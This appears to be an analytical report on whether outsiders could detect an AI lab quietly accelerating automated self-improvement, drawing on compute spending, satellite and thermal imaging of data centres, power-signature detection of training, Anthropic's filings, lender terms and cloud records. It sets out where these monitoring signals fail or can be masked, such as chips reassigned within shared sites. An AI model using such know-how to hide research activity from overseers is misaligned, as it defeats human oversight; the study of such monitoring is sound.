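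Ordinary growth isn't smooth, either. Anthropic reportedly doubled its compute spending between the first and second quarters of 2026, from about $3 billion to about $6 billion. Steady fourfold annual growth would have raised it by 41 percent, so spending ended up about 40 percent above trend in a single quarter. Customer demand adequately explains the jump, since Anthropic's annualised revenue had just risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. New computing capacity also arrives in large blocks. Anthropic's agreement to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre covered the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, perhaps a quarter of the capacity it was using at the end of 2025.

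If a lab's growth suddenly went from fourfold to tenfold a year, its fleet would be roughly 26 percent above trend after three months and 58 percent above after six. After about four and a half months, the gap would exceed the one that Anthropic's spending opened in the spring of 2026. An observer who had learned from that episode to attribute such gaps to customer demand would need at least that long to become suspicious.

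### What customers would notice

Moving chips from customers to research leaves less trace with suppliers, but it costs money. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If revenue fell in proportion to the number of chips serving customers, moving half of those chips would cost Anthropic $8.4 billion a quarter. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of over $40 billion in August, so the same cut would cost OpenAI about $1.7 billion a month.

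The true loss would probably be smaller, because a lab would choose which customers to restrict. According to Sacra, about 11,900 large customers brought in 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue over the previous year, and about 40 million smaller ones brought in the rest. The lab could protect the large accounts and tighten limits for everyone else. It could also raise prices. If it sold half as much at one and a half times the price, it would lose a quarter of its revenue.

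Anthropic could also afford to lose money for a while. It had $131 billion on hand, about fifteen times the quarterly loss in the harsher case, although it had committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. The commercial damage would last longer, because customers who moved to rivals might not come back and investors would see revenue stall. A lab would accept this only if it expected the research to be worth more than the business it gave up.

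Customers would quickly notice the change as tighter usage limits, slower answers or higher prices, but an ordinary chip shortage has the same effects. In spring 2026, a shortage was already a good explanation for any new usage limit. Axios reported in April that the largest cloud companies were on course for nearly $700 billion of capital spending that year, and that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to buying by Anthropic and OpenAI.

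Revenue is more informative than complaints. If customers are causing the shortage, the lab is serving more of them than ever, so its revenue should keep up with its spending on compute even as it tightens limits. If research is taking the chips, revenue should stall while the fleet keeps growing. In the example, moving 20 units to research would roughly halve revenue per dollar of compute. If a lab published its accounts, a change that large would be hard to miss.

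Smaller shifts are much easier to explain in other ways. Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its compute and infrastructure spending in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third, a drop of 17 percent. A lab that moved 7 of its 40 customer units to R&D would show about the same drop. Anthropic attributed the decline in its margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute that cost more than usual. The higher price could explain the whole decline if Anthropic paid about 50 percent more than normal, which is plausible in such a tight market. But a lab that had given its own chips to researchers might also have to rent more at short notice to keep its customers, at the same high prices.

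Comparing labs would help a little. A general chip shortage should raise rental prices and limit service to every lab's customers at once, so it would be odd for one lab to tighten its usage limits while rental prices fell and its rivals had spare capacity. Even then, the lab might have released a popular model. To rule that out, an observer would need to know whether the lab was processing more or fewer tokens for customers.

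## What chips, power and building sites show

Outsiders rarely know how many tokens a lab processes for its customers, but they can see much of the hardware that does the processing. The argument for watching that hardware comes largely from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave little physical trace, whereas compute needs large buildings, a lot of power and usually a complicated series of permits. The supply chain is also narrow. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only one other company can supply.

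The hardware has become much easier to notice since then. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a 20,000-chip cluster drawing a little over 25 megawatts (MW). According to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, the largest known site in late 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW, about forty times as much.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre doesn't reveal which models are running there. Learning that would require the owner to monitor how customers use the computers and report it. Outside signs are good evidence that computing capacity exists and partial evidence that it is busy, but they reveal little about what it is used for, which matters most for spotting self-improvement.

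### From the chip order to the electricity meter

Different people see a data centre take shape at different times:

| Sign | Who sees it | How early | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and memory orders | Chip and memory companies, cloud companies | Before delivery, which is often about three months before the chips start work | Computing capacity on its way to a buyer |
| Land and building permits | Local authorities, and the public where records are online | Often a year or more before opening | Planned buildings and equipment |
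| Grid connection requests | The utility or grid operator | Before it builds the substation | The most power the site could take from the grid |
| On-site generators | Air-quality regulators, neighbours, anyone with aerial photographs | Months before opening | Main or backup power supply |
| Cooling equipment | Anyone with detailed satellite images | Roughly three to eight months before opening, at one Texas site | How much heat the site can remove, and so how much computing it can run |
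| Electricity use | The site's operator and the utility | Only once the site is running | How busy the site is |

Chip orders are the most direct sign, but the lab often isn't the buyer. At Abilene in Texas, the flagship site of OpenAI's Stargate building programme, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Companies often don't disclose exact numbers, so Epoch AI estimates chip sales from financial reports and analysts' figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

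Memory is even harder to trace. The fast memory that a leading AI chip needs sits in the same package as the chip, so a memory maker may sell to a chip company, which sells to a cloud company, which rents to a lab. In 2026, demand from AI data centres caused a memory shortage that made phones and computers more expensive. Anyone could see that the industry was buying a lot of memory, but not how much was for any one lab.

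If one lab accounted for a tenth of the industry's demand for chips and suddenly increased its demand by 50 percent, total demand would rise by 5 percent. Josh You estimates that chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate they rise by 5 percent in less than three weeks.

Building sites can reveal a lab's plans much earlier. In Shackelford County, near Abilene, developers began clearing land for another Stargate site in August 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* reported that the site still had no working capacity in July 2026 and projected that it would reach 1,400 MW and cost $53 billion. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that construction took between just over a year and about 3.6 years across the sites Epoch AI tracked.

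Permit applications can give details that photographs lack. Backup generators usually run on diesel and pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit. The application can include the number and size of the generators, the number of buildings and blueprints.

Plans and announcements can be wrong, though. The data-centre company Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures at its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this claim with an image from earlier that month, which shows unfinished foundations. In August, what looked like the steel frame was still only nearing completion. An observer who relied on the announcement would have expected the capacity much too soon.

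Requests for grid power can also become public. In May 2025 the utility in Memphis, Tennessee, announced that Elon Musk's xAI was receiving 150 MW at its Colossus site and had asked for another 150 MW, which the utility expected to supply that autumn. So outsiders had several months' notice that the site's grid supply would double.

But developers increasingly generate their own power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that at least three of the seven US Stargate sites will use on-site gas plants to avoid long waits for a grid connection. Stargate developers are building 6.8 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by the data company Cleanview. Someone looking only at grid requests would miss much of this capacity.

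Gas turbines are visible from the air. xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines in Memphis, but photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35 there by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. The outsiders who discovered them were looking because they were worried about pollution, and they already knew where the site was.

### Estimating a data centre's chips from above

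Epoch AI combines these signs to estimate the size of individual data centres. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and databases, and sometimes by searching satellite images. Large AI data centres usually have rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish them from warehouses and factories.

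The estimate usually starts with the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI built a model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

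IT power is the power available to servers, networking and storage. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's total power capacity to its IT power. When it lacks better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips in a building by dividing its IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the power used by other equipment. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened.

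Abilene has eight buildings, and Epoch AI found six sources for each building's total power. Some were direct reports, and others came from the cooling and chip models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. It puts IT power at 103 MW per building, so the ratio of total to IT power is about 1.43, close to the usual 1.4.

Epoch AI estimates that the third and fourth buildings together hold 100,800 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 50,400 each, with about 2 kilowatts of IT power per chip. It infers the chip model from indirect evidence. The buildings have the same design as the first two but slightly larger cooling units, which suggests the same number of servers using a little more power. The timing also fits Nvidia's growing sales of the B300. Epoch AI counts each B300 as about 2.5 H100s, so one building equals about 127,000 H100s.

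The whole site therefore has 824 MW of IT power and the equivalent of just over a million H100s. At Epoch AI's standard figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, it cost about $31 billion. Developers began clearing the land in May 2024, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives these dates for the buildings:

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100 equivalents | Main evidence for the date |
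|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Satellite images and the developer's announcement |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | A regulatory filing and satellite images |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Images from March and an Oracle statement in April |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's call with investors |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | The progress of an earlier building |

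On its September call, Oracle said six of the eight buildings had been delivered, with a combined 618 MW. This is exactly six times Epoch AI's figure for one building, but it isn't an independent check on the cooling model, because the site's developer, Crusoe, had already reported 103 MW per building. The November date is less certain, because Oracle hadn't said when the last two buildings would be ready and Epoch AI assumed they would take about as long to finish as the third.

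Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Without company figures to support it, an estimate of 824 MW for Abilene would mean the true value was probably between about 590 and 1,150 MW. For a lab whose fleet quadruples every year, an error of that size could hide a three-month lead over its normal path.

Repeated images of the same site are more useful. If Epoch AI had the power per building wrong, it would probably make the same mistake for every building of that design, but it could still see the site double from four buildings to eight. Errors at different sites may also partly cancel out when an observer adds up the estimates, though a mistake in the model would affect many sites. Epoch AI initially estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic amount for a building of that size, because it had mistaken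 one kind of cooling equipment for another.

Counting megawatts also understates the growth in computing, because newer chips do more with the same power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has been doubling every ten months and the record for computing every seven. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the same power for every building at the site, but it estimates that the first, which opened in 2024, holds the equivalent of 40,000 H100s and projects about 400,000 for the fifth, in 2028. An observer who saw only the buildings and their cooling could not detect this difference in computing without knowing which chips were inside.

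On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. It listed 96 sites, mostly in the United States. Sites under 100 MW are easier to miss, and together they could hold a significant amount of compute. Some of Amazon's standard buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside, which makes them hard to measure from above.

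Coverage of a particular lab could be much higher or lower than 46 percent. If a lab enlarged its fleet by a fifth to expand its research, the new chips could easily be at sites the database doesn't cover.

### Whose capacity it is

Even when a data centre is well measured, it may be hard to tell which lab uses it. Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 of the 96 sites it lists but a user for only 71, and it marks some of those names as likely or speculative. For example, Google owns the chips in Omaha, but Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of them as speculative. Labs' agreements to rent capacity from cloud companies are often secret, and a lab may use only part of a site.

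A change of tenant may not be visible from above. OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene site from 1.2 to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Microsoft then made a deal with the same developer for the adjacent 900 MW site. Someone who followed the construction but didn't know about the deal could have overestimated OpenAI's capacity in Abilene by 75 percent.

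Shared sites also make it harder to spot a lab taking a larger share of existing capacity. If a cloud company reassigned one tenant's chips to another, the buildings would look the same and might use about as much power. Outsiders would have to learn of the change from one of the companies involved.

### Whether the chips are busy

A finished building may stand partly empty while the owner installs chips. In March 2026 the third and fourth buildings at Abilene looked complete from above, but Epoch AI didn't count them as operational until May. It had seen fewer cars parked there than at the first two buildings, and Oracle said in April that only 200 MW was running at the site.

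Ordinary satellite images show a site's construction much better than its operation. The Federation of American Scientists notes that once a site is finished, there may be little to see except vehicles, which show only that staff are probably there.

Heat is a better sign. In late 2025 the data company SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over Abilene and found that the heat exchangers on the first two buildings were warm. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, and its *Vulcan Weekly Research* calls the finding definitive evidence that the buildings were running AI workloads. Warm heat exchangers are good evidence that the equipment inside is working hard, but "definitive" is too strong for the AI part because any demanding computation would warm them.

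Satellites can now take thermal images too. SatVu, a company that sells them, says its images have a resolution of 3.5 metres, fine enough to pick out parts of a large industrial site. A future group of its satellites could pass over the same place up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK. Frequent thermal images would help an observer tell when a new building started operating, and perhaps whether it later stopped.

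Electricity meter readings are a better measure of how heavily a site is used, but they normally belong to the operator and its utility. If a site generates its own power, the utility's meter may miss much of the electricity used there. Epoch AI says that average power use at large AI data centres is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A site that went from the bottom of that range to the top would use a third more electricity without adding any equipment. Meter readings would clearly show the increase, which someone with only satellite images would probably miss.

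Even perfect readings might not show that a lab had moved chips from serving customers to research, because a lab short of compute has good reason to keep its chips busy on either task.

### What the chips are working on

Training and inference use power differently. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes how training typically keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, so from hour to hour it resembles a large, steady industrial load. Power use for customer inference rises and falls with requests, and the work each request needs is unpredictable.

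Faster measurements can pick up a more distinctive pattern. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, which uses less power. This cycle repeats about once a second and can appear in the power use of the whole site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method for finding the cycle with a meter that takes at least two readings a second. When the operator did not try to disguise training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

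These results come from simulations, because measurements from real data centres are proprietary. The simulated inference in particular has not been compared with real power readings. At a site that did no training, checking every five minutes with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would give about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this problem by combining a day's readings, which gave 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated runs without a main training job. But their method detects a regular rhythm, and other work, such as testing a model on a large batch of questions, can have one too.

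Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) also provide evidence from real hardware, on a much smaller scale, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained or ran 17 different AI models or did other kinds of computing. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on AI models it hadn't seen before. Gargiulo and Kulp haven't shown that this works on other types of chip, and the method requires physical access to the hardware.

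Even if both methods worked perfectly at a real data centre, their categories would be wrong for detecting self-improvement. They would show what kind of computing the chips were doing, but not who it was for or what the lab hoped to gain from it. For example, an agent writing code for the lab's researchers and an agent writing code for a customer are both doing inference. Similarly, a research experiment and the final training of a product can both involve training.

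Such monitoring could still detect a lab moving a data centre from serving customers to running training experiments, because the observer should see inference give way to training. But if the lab expanded its AI workforce first, the early part of an acceleration would appear as more inference, as would ordinary business growth.

A later paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), reaches a similar conclusion about outside signs in general. It considers how countries could check that others were following rules on large-scale AI. They would need to confirm that declarations about compute use were true and that there were no undeclared uses at known or hidden data centres. Satellite images and public information could help find hidden sites, and measuring power to distinguish training from inference could help with known ones. The paper counts all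 of these methods only as supplements, because each is too limited or too easy to get around to settle any of those questions alone.

They propose six stronger methods, any of which could in principle be enough if fully developed. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and physical sensors whose readings inspectors compare with the work the operator has declared. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. So the visibility that Sastry and colleagues describe helps inspectors find the data centres, but to establish what happens inside, they need access to the hardware or information from people who know.

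The technical methods need much more development before countries could rely on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but they depend on enough people knowing what the lab is doing and being willing to talk. Baker and colleagues point out that automation could reduce the number of people involved in developing AI. A lab that had automated most of its research might therefore have fewer employees who could reveal the automation.

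## What contracts, borrowing and company filings show

Besides a lab's employees, its lenders, shareholders and suppliers know something about its plans, because they ask questions before they provide money or chips. The law makes some of them publish part of what they learn. A contract also names the company renting a data centre, which a satellite image often can't show.

### How a lab pays for compute

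A lab can pay for compute with money from customers, by selling shares or by borrowing. It can also sign a contract to rent computing for several years, in which case a cloud company usually buys the chips and recovers the cost from the rent. Some suppliers also invest in the labs that buy from them. Each method leaves a different public record:

| Source of money | Where it appears | What an outsider can learn |
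|---|---|---|
| Private share sales | The lab's announcements, and reports by listed companies and funds that bought shares | Amount raised and share price, rarely the accounts |
| Public share sale | A prospectus, then quarterly reports | Revenue, costs, cash and future commitments |
| Multi-year cloud contracts | Announcements, and the cloud company's backlog | Total value, sometimes gigawatts |
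| Loans for chips and buildings | Bond documents and press reports | Amount, interest rate, delivery schedule, guarantors |
| Sales to customers | Quarterly reports, if the lab is listed | How fast the business is growing |

A backlog is money that customers have agreed to pay but the supplier hasn't yet earned. Cloud companies usually report it as a single total, so a large contract with a lab can appear as a jump with no customer named. US accounting rules also require a listed company to disclose any customer that provides at least 10 percent of its revenue. This rule exposes a small supplier's dependence on one lab. But Amazon and Alphabet each take in more than $100 billion a quarter, so Anthropic could have paid its whole third-quarter compute bill of nearly $10 billion to either one without reaching the threshold.

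Suppliers sometimes give more detail. According to the investment research firm 22V Research (2026), Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips (TPUs), indicated on a call with investors that Anthropic would need 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. Outsiders rarely see a lab's plans this clearly. The doubling looks ordinary, since OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025.

Another contract became public when SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Colossus data centres, issued a prospectus to sell its own shares. Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract with a 90-day exit, according to the investment firm InterCapital. The total could reach $45 billion by May 2029. By October, further deals had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The maximum had grown to 2.7 times its earlier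 level in about five months, whereas fourfold annual growth would have taken it to 1.8 times. But Anthropic may have been moving business to SpaceX from other suppliers, and a contract with a 90-day exit commits it to much less than the maximum.

### What lenders learn

Labs can borrow far more than their own finances seem to allow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

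In the largest deal, a special-purpose vehicle (a company that exists only for one transaction) can borrow up to $34.5 billion from investors to buy more than 1 GW of TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the investors. If the rent stops, they can sell the equipment, and Broadcom has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion is not guaranteed and is repaid last, so it pays 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt. Five more project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres for Anthropic, and Google guarantees part of the rent.

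These lenders have information that aerial photographs can't show. They release the money for the chips in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. But they mainly need to know whether the equipment will arrive and whether Anthropic will pay. If a lab's research were accelerating, lenders might well see it as a safer borrower, because better models should bring in more revenue. Its interest rates could then fall just when an outsider would want a warning.

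### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's prospectus is the fullest public account of a leading lab's finances. The company submitted a confidential draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June 2026 and published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Its initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

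The filing gives $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026 against $16.286 billion of revenue, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports. Forlini gives the second-quarter figures, and subtraction gives the first. Adding the third-quarter results, which came out separately, produces this:

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
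|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 |
| Third quarter | $16.8 billion | nearly $10 billion | $1.70 |

Rounded figures in earlier reports suggested that compute spending had doubled between the first and second quarters, which would have put it about 40 percent above a fourfold annual trend. The filing's more precise figures show a rise of 67 percent, about 18 percent above that trend. If a lab's growth rose from fourfold to tenfold a year, its spending would exceed the old trend by more than 18 percent after about two months, whereas exceeding it by more than 40 percent would take four and a half months.

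Much of that advantage disappears if the figures arrive late. Anthropic's second-quarter accounts became public almost four months after the quarter ended. As a listed company, it will now usually have to report within about six weeks of a quarter's end, but an acceleration that began early in a quarter could still run for more than four months before the first accounts covering it appeared.

Anthropic's future commitments are much larger than its current spending. Forlini reports commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion, under contracts lasting one to 20 years. Other totals also count leases of chips and data centres, including Mowshowitz's total of roughly $800 billion. Even that sum can be explained without an acceleration, because Anthropic would spend $800 billion in about two and a half years if its compute spending kept growing fourfold a year from its third-quarter level.

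Most of Anthropic's compute bill went to research and development. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third went to serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion, or 27 percent of the total. He also describes $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs for research, but this is more than the company's entire compute bill, so it is probably the whole research budget, including salaries.

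Anthropic also tells investors that it wants to automate its research. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", its phrase for recursive self-improvement. Anthropic warns in the filing that it could lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

The accounts are much less informative about how close Anthropic is to rapid self-improvement. Research agents, experiments and final training runs can all count as R&D, and accounting rules don't require a company to separate them.

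### Whether research would stand out from sales

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Growth on that scale could justify enormous computing orders even if research had not sped up. When Anthropic raised money in May, it said the new computing agreements would let it expand "at the pace our customers need". Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives this some support, estimating in the same month that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

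An unusual rise in revenue isn't clear evidence of faster research either. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total made the total grow faster without either company needing to speed up.

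Todd suggested watching whether revenue growth at Anthropic would slow once the company caught up with OpenAI. Its revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter, or about 4.4-fold at an annual rate. This slower growth fits the idea that Anthropic had mostly been gaining market share. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on models that customers liked less than OpenAI's, and expects growth to recover.

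A more direct approach is to compare research compute with customer compute. R&D's share of Anthropic's compute spending rose from about 60 percent in 2025, on Epoch AI's figures, to roughly 70 percent in the first half of 2026. Monthly spending on research compute roughly tripled between those periods, while the monthly cost of serving customers roughly doubled.

An outsider would expect to see roughly this if research were accelerating, but also if Anthropic had trained a much larger model or learned to serve customers more cheaply. The 2025 figures are also projections, and may divide costs differently from the audited accounts. Moving a cost from serving customers to research makes a company's sales look more profitable, so a small change in the split could reflect a change in bookkeeping.

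The filing also makes revenue per dollar of compute look like a weaker test of whether a lab is moving chips from customers to research. Anthropic earned about 66 cents per dollar of compute in 2025 and $1.82 in the first half of 2026, even though research was taking a larger share of compute. Revenue grew 14-fold in a year while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.35-fold, so each dollar spent on serving customers brought in about six times as much. When revenue per dollar spent on customers rises that quickly, a lab can give research a larger share of compute and still earn more per dollar of compute overall.

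In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $1.7 billion more on compute than it would have if compute spending had grown only as fast as revenue. That would more than pay for 2,000 researchers using agents at OpenAI's 90th-percentile rate all quarter. However, Anthropic blamed expensive short-term compute, which could also account for the full amount. Investors could ask Anthropic to explain the difference, but they would need its internal records to check the answer.

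Contracts can't settle whether a lab is rapidly improving its own AI, because the same chips are used for research and for serving customers. Axios reports that Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest. Anthropic has also built software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies, so a change in one supplier's sales may only mean that Anthropic has moved some work. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* announced a deal for up to a million TPUs and gave their purpose as "AI research and product development".

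Todd also suggests watching the price of renting chips, which is available much sooner than company accounts. He estimates that a chip renting for about $2 an hour could run ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If those workers became as useful as people, companies would pay far more for the chip. A large, lasting rise in rental prices would be evidence that AI labour had become more valuable. But labs and their customers would both compete for that labour, so you couldn't tell from the price whether any particular lab was using it to improve its own models.

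### Money that goes round in a circle

In November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to the Reuters article *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank was worried that stress in one part of such a system can spread to others. The same features make it harder to work out what a lab needs.

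Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, which agrees to spend it on that company's computers. The lab announces that it has raised $10 billion, the cloud company's backlog rises by $10 billion, and the same money later appears in the cloud company's revenue. An outsider who added these up would count $30 billion, although the cloud company had only got its own money back.

Circular financing also makes it unclear whether the lab or its suppliers wanted the expansion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites Amazon's quarterly report, which lists $8 billion invested in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Forlini lists further potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom and $20 billion from Google. A supplier that offers credit can persuade a lab to order sooner or order more, so a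 jump in orders may reflect easy credit as much as any change in the lab's research.

Special-purpose vehicles also make a lab's financing harder to trace, because the debt belongs to the vehicle rather than the lab. Before the TPU deal closed, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* noted reports that the parties meant to keep it off the balance sheet. Counting only Anthropic's own borrowing would miss most of the money behind those chips, while adding the vehicle's debt to Anthropic's lease commitments would count much of it twice.

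### What private investors are told

Labs show private investors forecasts, which companies usually leave out of a public offering because shareholders may sue if the forecasts prove misleading. Forecasts could be more useful than accounts for spotting an acceleration in advance. If a lab expected its compute to grow much faster than its sales, an investor could ask what the extra compute was for.

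Outsiders mostly see these forecasts when they leak. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 came from press reports of projections that Anthropic itself called "optimistic", which showed a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. OpenAI's audited accounts for the same year also leaked, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and showed close to half of its costs going to Microsoft. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to sell shares to the public in 2027. Until then, OpenAI has no duty to publish accounts like Anthropic's. Alphabet publishes accounts, but they cover Google DeepMind only as part of a much larger company.

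Private investors also have little reason to pass on a warning. They usually agree to keep a lab's figures confidential, and their shares gain value if the lab's research goes well.

### Whether a lab could pay its own way

A lab that could fund itself would no longer have to explain its plans to investors. Anthropic was already close to funding itself. Mowshowitz reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The headline loss of about $80 billion came from an accounting rule that raised the recorded cost of notes that convert into shares as Anthropic's shares rose in value. Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion of it. The public offering brought the total to about $212 billion.

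As long as revenue keeps up with compute spending, a company in this position doesn't need new investors. It could also manage without them for a long time if it put research first and let its business stall. Suppose Anthropic's revenue and other costs stayed at their third-quarter levels while its compute spending continued to grow fourfold a year. It would run out of cash after roughly 21 months. By comparison, Chan and colleagues calculated that progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half after full automation. If Anthropic stopped adding compute as well, it might not run out at all, because its third-quarter revenue exceeded its costs by an adjusted margin of 11 percent. (Adjusted figures leave out some expenses.)

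Anthropic owes much of the money it has committed to suppliers whether or not it uses the computing, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that customers had contracted to pay it only about $10.8 billion in future, a little over 1 percent of Mowshowitz's figure for its commitments. Anthropic says in the filing that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay what it owes. The contracts that secure its chips therefore also make it dependent on its customers. If sales fell, it would have to seek more money from lenders or investors, or renegotiate with suppliers.

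A lab could probably keep borrowing for some time. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of leading labs' compute in the near term, because institutions will lend against the labs' promises to pay rent. Long before it can do without lenders, a lab may therefore have to convince them that it can pay, which is different from convincing them that its research is safe.

### Who could act on the information

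Anthropic's public shareholders can learn a good deal about the company but have almost no control over it. According to the filing, the public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A single Class F share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. Class N shares, which belong mainly to strategic business partners, normally carry no vote.

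The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, has more power. It can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to include experts in AI safety and national security. If they learned of a dangerous acceleration, they could replace those directors. Mowshowitz doubts this safeguard is strong. He says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it serves good corporate governance more than AI safety.

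Shareholders could sell, but many might prefer to buy, because news that Anthropic was automating its research faster than expected would probably raise the share price. Anthropic had told them it was trying to do this, and the market valued the company at $1.5 trillion on its first day of trading (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). A fall in the price would matter most if Anthropic needed to sell more shares, and it had just raised enough money to avoid that for some time.

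Lenders pay out the money for Anthropic's chips in stages, which gives them a more practical way to apply pressure. But their contracts protect them against missed payments and late equipment, so a lab that kept paying its rent could speed up its research a great deal without giving them a reason to withhold money.

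## Whether cloud providers and chip suppliers would raise the alarm

Cloud companies have better evidence than lenders or shareholders about what a lab is doing, because they often run its computers. They assign, meter and repair the chips, so they don't have to estimate the lab's computing use from cooling fans or quarterly accounts. Whether they would warn anyone depends on how much they can tell from their records and on what they would lose by giving a warning.

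### What a cloud provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, studied the privacy policies of companies that rent out computing and interviewed six of them. They describe what such a provider usually knows about a client:

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, billing addresses, internet addresses | Yes, though a client can falsify some of it |
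| Billing records | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes, and a client can hardly alter them |
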